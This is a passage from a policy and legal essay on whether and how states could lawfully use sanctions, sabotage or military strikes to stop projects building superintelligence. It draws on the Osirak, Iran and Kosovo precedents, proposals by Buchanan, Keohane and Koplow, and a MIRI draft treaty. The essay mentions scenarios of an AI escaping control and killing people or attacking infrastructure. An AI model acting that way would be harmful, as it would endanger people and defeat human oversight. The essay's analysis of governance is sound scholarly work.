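Lawyers disagree about whether such consent lasts. Some say that a state that can consent on the day of an attack can also consent years earlier, if the clause is specific and the attackers stay within its terms. Others reply that the ban on aggression protects a country's people as well as its government, so consent must still exist when the force begins. If they are right, a government could revoke its consent at any time before the attack starts. A treaty can reduce this danger by stating exactly what members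 may attack and how long a state's consent lasts after it gives notice that it is leaving. It would still be easier to punish a member that cheats than a state that refuses to join, but a coalition that bombed a member over its protests could not be sure that a court would side with the coalition.

### Self-defence and imminence

Without consent or a Security Council resolution, a state may use force only in self-defence. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". On a strict reading, the victim can't use force until the attack begins. The United States, many other governments and a 2004 United Nations panel also accept force against an imminent attack.

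The classic test of imminence comes from the *Caroline* affair. In 1837, British forces from Canada crossed the Niagara River into the United States, killed at least one American and burned the *Caroline*, a steamboat that was supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means and no moment for deliberation". The judges at Nuremberg cited this test in 1946 when they rejected the claim that Germany had invaded Norway in self-defence.

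Israel claimed self-defence under Article 51 after it bombed the Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981, saying that Iraq meant to build a bomb and use it on Israel. Twelve days later, in Resolution 487, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter. The Council also recognised Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear programme, declared Iraq entitled to redress, and called on Israel to open its own nuclear sites to international inspectors. Britain's delegate, using the language of the *Caroline* case, said there had been no instant or overwhelming need for self-defence. Israel's case was also weaker because Iraq belonged to the NPT and had admitted inspectors, while Israel did neither.

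Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador, qualified her country's vote by explaining that the United States thought the attack illegal only because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. This left open whether a similar attack might be lawful after diplomacy had failed. The resolution imposed no sanctions, and Israel never paid Iraq for the damage. When Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, the Council did not respond. Syria had denied that the building was a reactor, so the Council's silence is poor evidence that governments had changed their view of the law.

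### The attack on Iran in 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran's leaders, missiles and nuclear programme, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. American officials variously said the aim was to protect Iranian protesters, change the regime, or defend the United States and its allies.

Most international lawyers who commented thought the Israeli and American attack on Iran was illegal. According to Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026), they broadly agreed that neither attacker had suffered an armed attack or faced an imminent one. The two countries had already bombed Iran in June 2025, which weakened the case for attacking again because that campaign had set back Iran's nuclear programme and ended in a ceasefire. Michael Schmitt, an American expert on the law of war, had thought Israel's June attack might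 be lawful, but shortly before the new campaign he and two colleagues saw no similar justification for another. President Trump said Iran was "going to attack first", yet the White House's formal report to Congress on 2 March did not mention an imminent attack.

D'Alessandra accepts that Iran posed real and lasting threats, but points out that a threat justifies force in self-defence only if it is imminent. She also rejects protecting protesters as a legal ground for force. Iran's government had killed at least 7,000 of them in January, but most states and lawyers hold that only the Council can authorise force to stop a government from killing its own people. Russia falsely claimed to be protecting people from their own government when it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

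Charles Dunlap, a retired American military lawyer at Duke University, takes the opposite view in *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran*. He argues, among other things, that the United States and Iran were already at war. He cites the seizure of the American embassy in 1979, attacks by Iranian-backed militias on American troops in Iraq, and more than 170 militia attacks on American forces between October 2023 and early 2024. If the fighting never ended, the United States did not need to show before each new operation that another attack was imminent.

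Some of those attacks were serious enough to justify force at the time. But a war that has supposedly lasted 47 years would allow either side to bomb the other at any time. Iran could cite the June 2025 attack to claim the same right. The argument also would not help a coalition against superintelligence, because the coalition would usually be at peace with the country it wanted to bomb.

Another of Dunlap's arguments would matter much more to such a coalition. He says that imminence no longer depends only on time, and that a state may act in its "last window of opportunity" to defend itself. He cites an Obama administration policy report and the *Tallinn Manual*, a guide to the law on cyber operations written by experts, most of whom preferred this test to a strict time limit. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, said that within about 18 months Iran would have had so many missiles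 and drones that nobody could act against it. Dunlap adds that Iran had about 970 pounds of highly enriched uranium before the June 2025 attack, and that inspectors could no longer say for certain where it was.

This is a sensible answer to the objection that Webster's test requires a state to wait until defence is impossible, and McMahan made the same moral point about Osirak. But it does not show that an attack is coming. The experts asked whether a state that failed to act now would be unable to defend itself "when that attack actually starts", which assumes that someone is going to attack. If Iran has decided to use its missiles, having only one chance to destroy them is a reason to act soon. But Dunlap has stronger evidence of Iran's capability and hostility than of any such decision.

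### Is building superintelligence an armed attack?

The draft on If Anyone Builds It asserts that, because superintelligence would threaten everyone so quickly, self-defence under Article 51 may require action before anyone has built it. It calls this right "longstanding precedent". States have long had a right to defend themselves, but neither the resolution on Osirak nor the legal opinions on Iran support using it against a project that may become dangerous later.

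The *Caroline* test would exclude nearly every strike on a data centre under construction. The last-window test would be easier to pass, because a coalition could plausibly argue that nobody could stop a superintelligence once it was running, but the coalition would still have to identify an armed attack. A company training a model to cure cancer is not attacking anyone in the ordinary legal sense, even if its model would escape and kill people. Corn and Jensen concluded that China's development of AI was "extremely unlikely" to count as a use of force or an imminent armed attack against the United States. They were writing about an openly competitive programme with military uses, so the case for self-defence against a peaceful project in a neutral country would be even weaker.

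The legal position would change if an AI system had already begun to attack power grids or weapons systems. Many governments accept that a state may defend itself against an armed group that no government controls, as the United States did after September 2001, and they might extend this to an AI that nobody controls. If they did, the law would allow force, but by then, if MIRI is right, force could no longer help.

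Lawyers could try to close this gap by reading "armed attack" to include building anything that might destroy humanity. But each state has its own right of self-defence, with or without a treaty, so under that reading any government that believed MIRI's warnings could already claim a right to bomb data centres in California. This is the danger Luban saw in a general licence for preventive war.

Another legal plea, necessity, fits the danger better. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, accepts that a state may sometimes break an obligation when that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. In 1997 the International Court of Justice said that even a distant peril could be imminent if it was certain and inevitable. Necessity might excuse a state that broke a trade agreement to keep chips from a dangerous project. But it could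 not excuse bombing the project's building, because the plea cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory norm.

### Illegal but legitimate

Many governments reacted mildly to the attack on Iran, though their own lawyers might have wanted a stronger response. Canada and Australia supported it within hours. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that classifying it under international law would have "relatively little effect". Belgium's foreign minister admitted it did not comply with the rules but called it "justified for global security". Spain was the first EU member to oppose it outright, and Italy later joined in calling it illegal. China and Russia condemned it, and the African Union condemned both the attack and Iran's retaliation. Just Security cautions that such statements do not always reflect a principled reading of the law, since some of the governments that condemned this attack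 had not condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

The article suggests that some Western governments were treating the attack as "illegal but legitimate". The phrase became well known in 2000, when an independent commission applied it to NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia the year before. NATO was trying to stop Serbian forces from killing and expelling Albanians in Kosovo. It acted without the Council's approval because Russia and China would have vetoed a resolution authorising force. Russia asked the Council to condemn the bombing, but lost the vote by twelve to three. West African states also intervened in Liberia and Sierra Leone without authorisation, and the Council approved afterwards.

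A coalition facing a veto could try to follow these examples by bringing its evidence to the Council and showing that at least nine members supported a strike and only one permanent member was blocking it. That would not make the strike lawful, but it would show that the attackers had persuaded other governments. The United States and Israel had no such support in the Council for attacking Iran, and their allies' reluctance to criticise them is not a good substitute.

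Lawyers object that the phrase lets every government excuse itself by its own morality, even for an act that others may consider a crime. The danger is smaller if a state that breaks the law admits it, accepts an independent inquiry and pays compensation, because the rule then still does something to restrain the next state. The danger is much greater if governments stop caring whether an attack is legal, which Merz's remark seems to encourage.

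Just Security also discusses the idea that no law can require a state to wait for its own destruction. Israel, which Iran's leaders have long said they want to destroy, has no legal right to strike before an attack is imminent, and a deadlocked Security Council gives it no other protection. In 1996, the International Court of Justice considered a related question and could not decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake.

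Both sides in a dispute over superintelligence could use this argument. A state that feared extinction could claim a right to bomb a rival's data centre, and the rival could claim that it had to build superintelligence first to survive. Only an agreed rule, or a body that could judge between them, would settle which claim should prevail.

### Rules on building

The law on force regulates little of what states do before a war. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, calls it short-sighted because it concentrates on how wars start and how armies fight them, and neglects the peacetime development of technologies such as AI. Separate treaties cover much of this for nuclear and biological weapons.

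International law may already require states to take care over the AI agents they allow people to develop and deploy on their territory, according to an article in Just Security. If a government ignored that duty, the states it harmed could respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be illegal, such as suspending a trade agreement. Countermeasures cannot legally include force, and the duty is too vague to determine when a company must stop training a model.

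More specific rules would help, and some international lawyers are calling for them. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) argue that international legal efforts to regulate AI are urgently needed, given the warnings from the heads of AI companies. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Its sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that governments can limit the development and release of the most advanced AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits.

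Limits of that kind would make the lawful route easier to follow, though they would not create a new right to use force. The Council could adopt them for every state, as it did with the duties in Resolution 1540, and a later request for sanctions or force could then rest on an auditor's finding that a particular state had broken them. A permanent member could still veto the request to protect an ally, but it would have to do so despite a documented violation of a rule it had itself accepted.

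## How could a treaty decide when force may be used?

If a permanent member of the Security Council vetoed action against a proven violator, the other states would have to tolerate the forbidden project or destroy it illegally. A well-designed treaty might spare them that choice. Its drafters would have to settle who judges the evidence, who can stop an attack, and how fast to decide. A government that acts overnight may bomb the wrong building, but if a body deliberates for months, it may be too late to act.

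### Penalties for attacking and for blocking

Governments rarely pay for being wrong about preventive force. One that attacks on bad evidence can plead good faith, and one that vetoes a justified attack need not answer to anybody. Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, proposed to penalise both mistakes. They start from the basic human rights of everyone, including people in the suspected country. They argue that preventive war is justifiable only through an institution that protects weak states from unjustified attacks without making inaction too dangerous. Their procedure would work like this:

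1. A government that wants to attack signs a contract with a diverse group of states, accepting the later steps as a condition of approval.
2. It presents its evidence to the Security Council before acting, and agrees to let an impartial body judge it afterwards.
3. After the attack, that body checks whether the government told the truth and used proportionate force. It also checks what the opponents of the attack had said.
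4. Other states impose sanctions on whichever side the review finds at fault.

If the Council blocks the attack, the government can take its case to a coalition of democracies, which would have its own checks before and after any attack.

An attacker that failed the review would owe compensation and lose most of its say in running any territory it had occupied, though it would still have to provide food, medical care and order there. Buchanan and Keohane compare states that stay out to conscientious objectors, who may refuse to fight but must accept similar burdens and risks, for example by serving as medics.

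A powerful state might promise all this and then refuse to pay, so the authors suggest that it deposit assets with a third party beforehand, as in the 1981 settlement that ended the American hostage crisis in Iran. A permanent member might also veto the findings against itself. To prevent this, the Council could decide in advance to treat votes on the review as procedural, since procedural votes pass with nine votes and cannot be vetoed. The permanent members would have to accept this before they knew whose attack would be under review.

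They might accept it because it would make their warnings easier to believe. Buchanan and Keohane cite the economist George Akerlof, who showed that buyers who cannot tell good used cars from bad ones distrust every seller. A government with secret intelligence faces similar distrust because others cannot check its claims, and a large deposit would reassure them as a dealer's guarantee reassures buyers. Approval also brings allies who share the cost. Other countries paid about 80 per cent of the cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Council had authorised. The Iraq war went ahead without the Council's authorisation, and the United States was at first paying over 80 per cent of its cost.

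The invasion of Iraq would have been fairly easy for the reviewers to judge, since the invaders found no banned weapons. The bombing of a data centre would be harder. Inspectors could count the chips and perhaps recover records of a forbidden training run, but they could not find out whether the finished system would have killed anyone.

The penalty for blocking has a worse problem, which is that nobody would be left to impose it if a veto protected a project that then killed everyone. The threat of a later review could therefore deter reckless attacks on AI projects much better than it could deter reckless vetoes. It would deter reckless vetoes better if the danger were one that most people would survive, such as a single nuclear weapon.

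The fallback coalition is also less suitable for superintelligence than for the cases it was designed for. China would have no vote in it, even though no ban could work without China. The political scientist Inis Claude compared the Council's veto to a fuse in an electrical circuit, which cuts the power before the wires catch fire. He thought that, for safety's sake, the Council should be unable to act when great powers are in sharp conflict. A coalition that approved bombing a Chinese ally over China's veto would bypass this safeguard in the kind of conflict it was meant for.

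### Can a procedure make the target a fair one?

Banta (2018) criticizes such schemes but counts Buchanan and Keohane's among the most sophisticated. Its main moral difficulty concerns the people under attack. Lee (2005), in *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal*, argued that anyone defending a preventive attack must show that the target is morally liable to it. He thought Buchanan and Keohane had failed to show this for a state that others only expect to commit aggression.

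Lee thinks people may defend themselves against an attacker who isn't to blame, because that attacker is still causing the harm, but may not harm an innocent bystander, who isn't causing it. A state that has attacked nobody looks more like the bystander, no matter how many governments have voted to bomb it.

Lee also rejects several ways around this problem. Buchanan and Keohane start from the belief that states may sometimes use force to stop massive human rights violations. Lee thinks it is a mistake to treat prevention as morally similar, because those violations are already under way. Lee also argues that the body that reviews the evidence beforehand is not a real court. It might become one, but too slowly to provide legal justification for governments that want to act now.

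He considered Walzer's idea that a "supreme emergency" can override the rules of war, and raised two objections to using it here. Walzer's exception concerns how armies fight, not whether they may start a war, and it requires a far greater harm than weapons of mass destruction usually threaten. The second objection is weak against a technology that could kill everyone, but the first still applies.

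Buchanan and Keohane's *Justifying Preventive Force* (2005) defended the view that preventive force can be justified if an appropriate institution makes the decision. Criminal law, which their original article cites, suggests how such an institution could decide. Police may arrest people who have agreed to commit a murder and begun to prepare for it, even though nobody has been hurt yet. The conspirators are liable for what they have already done, and a court must establish whether they did it.

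So Lee is right that a fair vote cannot make an innocent state liable to attack, but the proposal does not need it to. Liability has to come from the target's conduct, and the institution makes it less likely that the attackers have misjudged that conduct. A builder who is already exposing everyone to a grave risk has done something the institution can judge, while a state that is merely hostile may not have. This reply does not address harm to the cleaners and electricians in the building.

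### A treaty body without a veto

Koplow (2016), a law professor at Georgetown University, asks in *You're Gonna Need a Bigger Boat* how states could enforce a "Zero Treaty" abolishing all nuclear weapons. He thinks no nuclear power could safely disarm if a single veto might protect a cheater. The usual remedies would not help much, because if the other members suspended their own promises or rebuilt their arsenals, they would wreck the treaty, and the race to rearm could be the most dangerous time of all. They could not always claim self-defence either, since a secret bomb programme might not yet threaten any particular country.

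Koplow proposes that the treaty give a new organisation the power to authorise force. The Security Council would keep the main responsibility, and the new body would step in when a veto, or the threat of one, had stopped the Council from acting. The decision would be put to a vote of all the members or of an executive council of a few dozen. Koplow expects the treaty to require more than a simple majority but not unanimity. All five permanent members of the Security Council would belong and would probably lead, but none could block a decision alone. As a further safeguard, the majority might have to include most states in the region concerned, or those with the most at stake.

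The treaty would also need a default for when the body fails to agree. Koplow describes two models from existing treaties on inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to cancel it, which he calls a red-light system. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, an inspection needs a green light from 30 of the council's 51 members. It makes sense to let inspections proceed by default, since a mistaken one wastes some time and causes embarrassment, but the fact that a mistaken bombing kills people is a strong reason to require a positive vote before using force. Koplow leaves open how quickly the body should decide, and sets aside who would do the fighting and who would pay.

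A treaty that authorizes force faces a legal difficulty, because the UN Charter overrides conflicting treaties and states cannot contract out of the ban on aggression. Koplow answers that the treaty would not conflict with the ban, because force is not truly "against" a state that has requested it beforehand. The action would not take the state's territory, and it would rest on the state's free decision to join. States can consent to more drastic things, as East Germany did in 1990 when it agreed to stop existing as a state.

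Other lawyers reply that the right to do something drastic doesn't always include the right to do something less drastic. International law has no rule against two states merging, but it has a very strong one against war. States also can't validly agree to certain things, such as slavery.

Koplow admits that consenting to an attack on oneself sounds almost incoherent, since a state that still agreed would not resist. The idea makes sense only because a later government may reject what an earlier one signed. He therefore considers the permanence of consent the hardest part of his argument. The legal scholar David Wippman has proposed requiring a state's consent both when it signs and when the intervention takes place, but a cheater would refuse the second time. Koplow calls the question "a close case" but concludes that the treaty would be valid. Buchanan and Keohane, in *Precommitment Regimes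 for Intervention*, also propose using advance commitments to supplement the Security Council.

Even if he is right about the law, his design fits nuclear disarmament better than AI. Under a Zero Treaty the great powers would have given up their nuclear weapons, so a vote to use force against one of them might be carried out. An agreement on superintelligence would leave those weapons in place. A council could vote to bomb a Chinese data centre, but its members would probably not dare to do it. The lack of a veto would matter mostly for smaller states whose powerful allies could otherwise block the use of force against them.

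The new body would also have power only over states that had joined. Koplow leaves holdouts to the Security Council or the wider community of nations, as happens now. He expects few holdouts, because a Zero Treaty could hardly take effect while many states stayed outside it. MIRI's agreement, by contrast, could start with two members and leave out nearly every other country.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

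Scher and colleagues wrote the latest text of MIRI's draft, dated November 2025, and MIRI still treated it as current in May 2026. Article XII contains the rules on Protective Actions.

Under the draft, a member may act when there is "credible evidence" that any state or other actor, inside or outside the agreement, is working towards superintelligence in breach of the agreement's rules, or is about to. The draft does not define credible evidence, but it counts unauthorised development above the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. This covers well-meaning builders, whom Walzer's test would miss, but it treats harmless violations the same way.

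A member normally has to try milder measures before using force. Article XII gives trade restrictions and economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans, and an appeal to the Security Council as examples, so a member could try other measures instead, and it never needs the Council's approval. It may skip milder measures in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and nothing in the article prevents it from deciding for itself that a situation qualifies.

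The permitted actions include:

- cyberattacks that sabotage AI development
- interception or seizure of large groups of chips
- military strikes on AI hardware
- disabling particular facilities or assets that directly enable the work

The list is narrower than a general licence for war, but it is unclear whether it covers a power station that supplies both a data centre and a hospital. Any action must be necessary and proportionate, and members must limit harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". A final text should drop that phrase, because the laws of war forbid excessive harm to civilians even when a mission seems to require it.

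When the action starts, or as soon as security allows, the attacker must publish a statement that explains the protective purpose, names the activities and assets under attack, sets out the conditions for stopping, and promises to stop once the target meets them. This would make it harder for a government to change its reasons partway through, as American officials did over Iran in 2026.

The draft forbids using a Protective Action to gain territory or resources, change a regime or pursue wider military goals. It also bans annexation and permanent occupation, but not temporary occupation. The action must end without delay if the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ceased, if inspectors verify that the target has surrendered or destroyed its chips, or if the attacker decides that the threat has passed. The coalition's certificate could restrain an attacker that wanted to continue,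 but the United States and China can each veto decisions of the technical body that would probably issue it.

Members promise not to treat "measured" Protective Actions as provocations or answer them with reprisals or sanctions. But a member that had just lost a data centre would have to decide within hours whether the strike counted as measured, and its generals might not want to wait for a ruling. The promise would be more useful for keeping third countries out of the fight than for restraining the member that was hit.

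Afterwards, an Executive Council reviews whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly aimed. If it was not, the Council can order extra monitoring, make the attacker give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions against the attacker. The draft sets no deadline for the review and provides no compensation for victims.

### One government can act alone

A single member may judge the evidence, decide that the matter is urgent and attack without asking the Executive Council or anyone else. The Council may recommend a Protective Action, but no member has to wait for its recommendation. The review takes place after the attack.

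The Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China, and it decides by consensus. A finding that an attack was unjustified presumably needs consensus too, so either country could block a finding against itself. The two could still act together to punish an attack by another country, such as Japan.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It*, spread this power more widely. It would create an international agency answerable to a conference of all members. The agency's Executive Council would have fifteen seats, five for the permanent members of the Security Council and ten for states elected by the conference, and would decide by majority with no veto. Article XII, which is nearly the same in both versions, already allowed one member to act alone. But under the earlier text, eight council members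 could condemn an American strike, and the council had to report every review to the conference. The November text removes the conference and the elected seats.

Scher and colleagues argue that the change is realistic. The United States and China lead in AI and would want to rely on their own intelligence agencies and give up as little freedom of action as possible. A small council can also change the rules quickly. These are fair reasons for giving the two countries a large role, but not for letting each judge its own compliance.

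The change also affects who sees the evidence. Under the November text, the agreement's technical body passes everything it learns to the United States and China, but other members see sensitive material only if the council chooses to share it. Members such as Brazil or Kenya might therefore be bound by their promise not to punish a strike even though they had never been able to examine the evidence for it.

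Scher and colleagues set short deadlines for disputes, hoping that members would wait for a ruling before attacking. They also concede that "no agreement can prevent a party" from acting when it thinks its security requires it. That is true of any treaty, but a treaty can still make unilateral action illegitimate and damaging to the state that takes it, whereas this one authorises it. The notes cite precedents including the Stuxnet worm, the 2025 strikes on Iran and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. The Security Council had not explicitly approved any of these, so they show that governments take such action, but not that an agreement can restrain them.

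### A hidden cluster

Suppose a state outside the agreement has smuggled in 10,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips. The annotations on If Anyone Builds It estimate that 16 of these chips cost around $500,000 in 2025 and would need about two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the limit on a training run. If the larger cluster were equally efficient, it would cost about $300 million and pass the limit in a little over a day. A run a hundred times the limit would take about four months.

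Intelligence agencies could probably find a site of this size. Satellites detect the heat, and an engineer who has fled the country reports that training began three days ago. The engineer's report matters because the chips might only be running existing models. The government replies that the computer is for medical research and turns inspectors away.

| Design | Who decides on a strike | How fast | Who can stop it |
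|---|---|---|---|
| Review procedure with penalties | The Security Council, or a coalition of democracies if it refuses | No fixed deadline | Any permanent member in the Council, but not in the coalition |
| Treaty body without a veto | The Security Council, because this state never joined | No fixed deadline | Any permanent member |
| Draft agreement on superintelligence | Any member of the agreement | As soon as its forces are ready | Nobody, until the target meets a condition for stopping |

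Under Buchanan and Keohane's procedure, the accusing government would deposit its assets and bring the satellite pictures and the engineer's account to the Security Council. If Russia vetoed a strike, the democracies could still approve one. Inspectors would later examine the wreckage, and if they found a medical computer, the attacker would lose its deposit. The procedure would give the accused state's people some protection from a careless accusation, although they would have no vote.

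Koplow's new body could not authorise a strike, because the state had never consented to its power. If the state had been a member, a large majority could have approved a strike despite Russia's objection.

MIRI's draft treaty would be the fastest by far, but most of its safeguards would not apply to non-members. When one member accuses another of a violation, the accused government must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Executive Council agrees to an inspection, the accused must open the site within 24 hours. These rules do not bind non-members, the countries against which force is most likely. The council could ask a non-member for information, but a member could attack before the answer came.

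The limit is deliberately far below the level MIRI expects to be dangerous, so passing it does not mean that disaster is hours away. Unless there was evidence of an unusually powerful training method, both the Security Council and a coalition of democracies would have time to meet. But a government eager to use force could cite the four months to argue that the limit had already been passed and the matter was urgent. A good emergency clause would therefore measure urgency by when the danger might become impossible to stop, not by when the builder broke the rule.

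### What the draft could borrow

A treaty cannot give its members a legal right to bomb a state that has not joined, but it can limit what they do to such a state, because they have consented to the limits. MIRI's draft could therefore use parts of the other two designs even to govern force against non-members.

In ordinary cases, a member could attack only if a large majority of a broad council voted for it. In an emergency, a red-light rule might work better. A member that wanted to attack would show the council its evidence and could attack after, say, 24 hours unless a majority forbade it. The delay would make the attack less of a surprise, and the target might evacuate its staff or move its chips. Evacuation would be welcome, and 10,000 chips with their power and cooling equipment are hard to move in a day.

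The attacker would deposit money before the attack to compensate the victims of any mistake, and would have no vote in the review afterward. The United States and China might reject these terms because the present draft gives them more freedom. Smaller countries could reasonably refuse to join, or to promise not to retaliate, unless the treaty included these terms.

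## What must be tried before force, and what makes the threat believable?

Under MIRI's draft, members would normally try milder measures before force, but each could decide for itself when to skip them. That decision would depend a lot on what the government already wanted, since one that wants to strike will usually think sanctions hopeless, and one that wants to avoid a fight can always suggest more talks.

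### Why nobody can try everything

Taken literally, "last resort" means a government must try every alternative before it fights. Michael Walzer objected that this would make war impossible, because "we can never reach lastness". A diplomat can always propose another meeting, and sanctions can always run for another month. Aloyo adds in *Just War Theory and the Last of Last Resort* that the literal reading wastes time on measures with almost no chance of working. For example, sanctions were unlikely to stop the Syrian government's atrocities within a few years, but the literal reading would have required them before anyone used force to save lives.

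That is why the usual version of the condition, which the proposal adopts, covers only measures with a reasonable chance of working in time. Aloyo rejects even this version, because peaceful measures can do more harm than violent ones. Broad sanctions may deprive a whole population of medicine, and a delay may let the target arm itself, so that a later war kills more people. He would drop the condition and ask which policy with a reasonable chance of success does the least severe harm to innocent people. *Last Resort and Proportionality* keeps the condition but defines it similarly, as the least evil means of resistance.

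Aloyo is right that a coalition should not starve a country to avoid bombing one building. But refusing to sell chips to a builder, or freezing its assets, does little harm to anyone else. Without the last-resort condition, a government that wanted to attack would also find it easier to decide that attacking was the least harmful choice. *The Alternatives, Just War Theory, and Pacifism* defends "Presumptive Last Resort", and a presumption seems about right here. The attacker would have to show that milder measures would fail or do more harm. The philosopher John Lango, whom Aloyo quotes, wants "clear and convincing evidence" of this.

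How long a coalition should wait depends mostly on whether it could still strike later. Suppose sanctions have a 40 per cent chance of stopping a project and a strike has a 90 per cent chance. If the strike would work equally well in six months, trying sanctions first and striking only if they fail gives a 94 per cent chance of success, and a 40 per cent chance that no strike is needed. But if the builder could use those six months to move its chips into a mountain, reducing a later strike's chance of success to 30 per cent, the same sequence would succeed only 58 per cent of the time. So a government that wants to skip sanctions should have to show that waiting would take away its chance to act, not merely that sanctions might fail.

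### From shared interest to sabotage

In *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), MIRI president Soares describes the order in which states should act against a superintelligence project. He would rely first on every government realising that building it is against its own interest, then on monitoring and whatever means a treaty provides for shutting a project down. If those fail, he would use "non-violent sabotage" like the Stuxnet worm, and military force only when everything else has failed. He thinks good diplomacy should prevent matters from getting that far.

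Many measures are possible between monitoring and sabotage. The Carnegie Endowment's *Strengthening Enforcement*, written shortly before the NPT's 2005 review conference, proposes several for nuclear weapons. Exporters would report every sale of sensitive equipment to the international inspectors, so that any unreported sale would be clearly illegal. Banks would refuse loans to companies that had helped weapons programmes. A state that left the NPT would have to dismantle or return the nuclear equipment that other countries had sold it. If it refused, the Security Council or the suppliers could authorise destroying the equipment "as a last resort".

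Much of this would work for AI. Treaty members could sell chips on condition that the buyer return them if it leaves the agreement. A buyer that left and kept the chips would be breaking its contract, which would give the coalition a stronger complaint than it has against a state that never promised anything.

Whether sabotage should be tried before force or already counts as force depends on how force is defined. Aloyo counts only direct physical force against a person's body as violence. By that definition, Stuxnet was not violent, because it broke centrifuges and hurt nobody, and bombing an empty data centre would not be violent either. The lawyers who count Stuxnet as force judge by physical damage instead.

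It would be more useful to judge sabotage by the harm the saboteur should expect it to cause. Someone who corrupts a project's training data wastes the builder's time and money. A hacker who shuts down a power station to stop a data centre may kill patients in a hospital on the same grid, and so should have to meet the same conditions as a bomber pilot. Wrecking machinery, as Stuxnet did, is also a use of force, but usually a milder one than bombing, so a coalition should try it after sanctions and before an air raid.

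Secret sabotage is also a poor way to enforce a rule. The engineers may mistake it for an ordinary fault, in which case the builder doesn't learn that it has been caught or what it must do to stop the attacks. The effect may also be temporary. Bateman, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment who has taken part in talks on rules for cyber operations, pointed out that Israel and the United States later bombed Iran anyway. Soares replied that one starts with delaying actions. That is sensible if governments use the delay to negotiate.

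### How well sanctions and treaties work

Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that the bad reputation of sanctions for stopping nuclear programmes is misleading because it ignores the governments that never started one. That reputation comes from Pakistan and North Korea, which built bombs despite sanctions. Miller analysed countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, collected cases of American sanctions against nuclear programmes, and studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail.

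Nicholas Miller of Brown University found that sanctions had been ineffective against nuclear weapons programmes already under way but had helped to deter new ones. He counted nearly a dozen countries that started programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple that had done so since. In the late 1970s, Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions believable, which gave governments that depended on American trade or protection a strong reason not to begin a programme. Those that began one anyway were mostly isolated regimes with little to lose, so the sanctions imposed on them nearly always failed.

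It is hard to say how much of the decline is due to sanctions, because other things changed in those years too. More states joined the NPT, and an American ally with a lot to lose from sanctions also had American protection, so it had less need for a bomb. Still, the political scientist Julia MacDonald, quoted in ISSF's *Roundtable 11 9* on Miller's later book, found the emphasis on sanctions "convincing and supported by a significant body of evidence".

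If AI follows the same pattern, a coalition should announce its sanctions before anyone starts building, because sanctions probably won't stop a project already under way. The coalition should also want outsiders to depend on it. Miller (2017) found in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that countries with nuclear power were no more likely than others to seek the bomb, partly because inspectors were watching them and partly because they had more to lose from sanctions. A country that rents computing power from treaty members would be in a similar position, which gives the coalition a selfish reason to share safe AI.

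The most likely builders of superintelligence are in the United States and China. Neither country depends on another the way Taiwan and South Korea depended on the United States, so sanctions would work much better against smaller states than against these two.

In a 2022 review of the evidence on treaties in general, Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and their colleagues looked for every study that had measured a treaty's effects. One of them explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that they searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies, about 82 of which gave enough detail to combine statistically. They analysed 53 treaties.

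Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims, while treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, the sea and security had no measurable effect overall. Among these weaker treaties, the only design choice linked to better results was an enforcement mechanism, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. The Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results and was associated with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may have signed the convention for diplomatic credit, knowing they would face little penalty for breaking it.

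These results are a good reason to put penalties in a treaty on superintelligence. The penalties studied were fines, sanctions and expulsion, so the results are not evidence for bombing. They also don't prove that the penalties caused the better outcomes, because governments may accept penalties mainly for promises they already intend to keep. Inspectors are still useful despite the finding on oversight, because a violation must be detected before it can be punished, but inspections may achieve little if violations have no consequences.

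Treaties negotiated in smaller groups also seemed to do better, perhaps because large groups weaken the text until everyone can accept it. This supports MIRI's plan to begin with the United States and China, although a pact between two governments has less standing with other countries.

### When the threat is enough

A government is likely to obey a rule if it believes that breaking it will bring a painful punishment and that obeying will avoid one. If every government believes this, nobody builds the forbidden technology and the coalition never has to attack. A threat that works perfectly therefore won't appear in a count of strikes, just as the most successful sanctions in Miller's account were the ones nobody had to impose.

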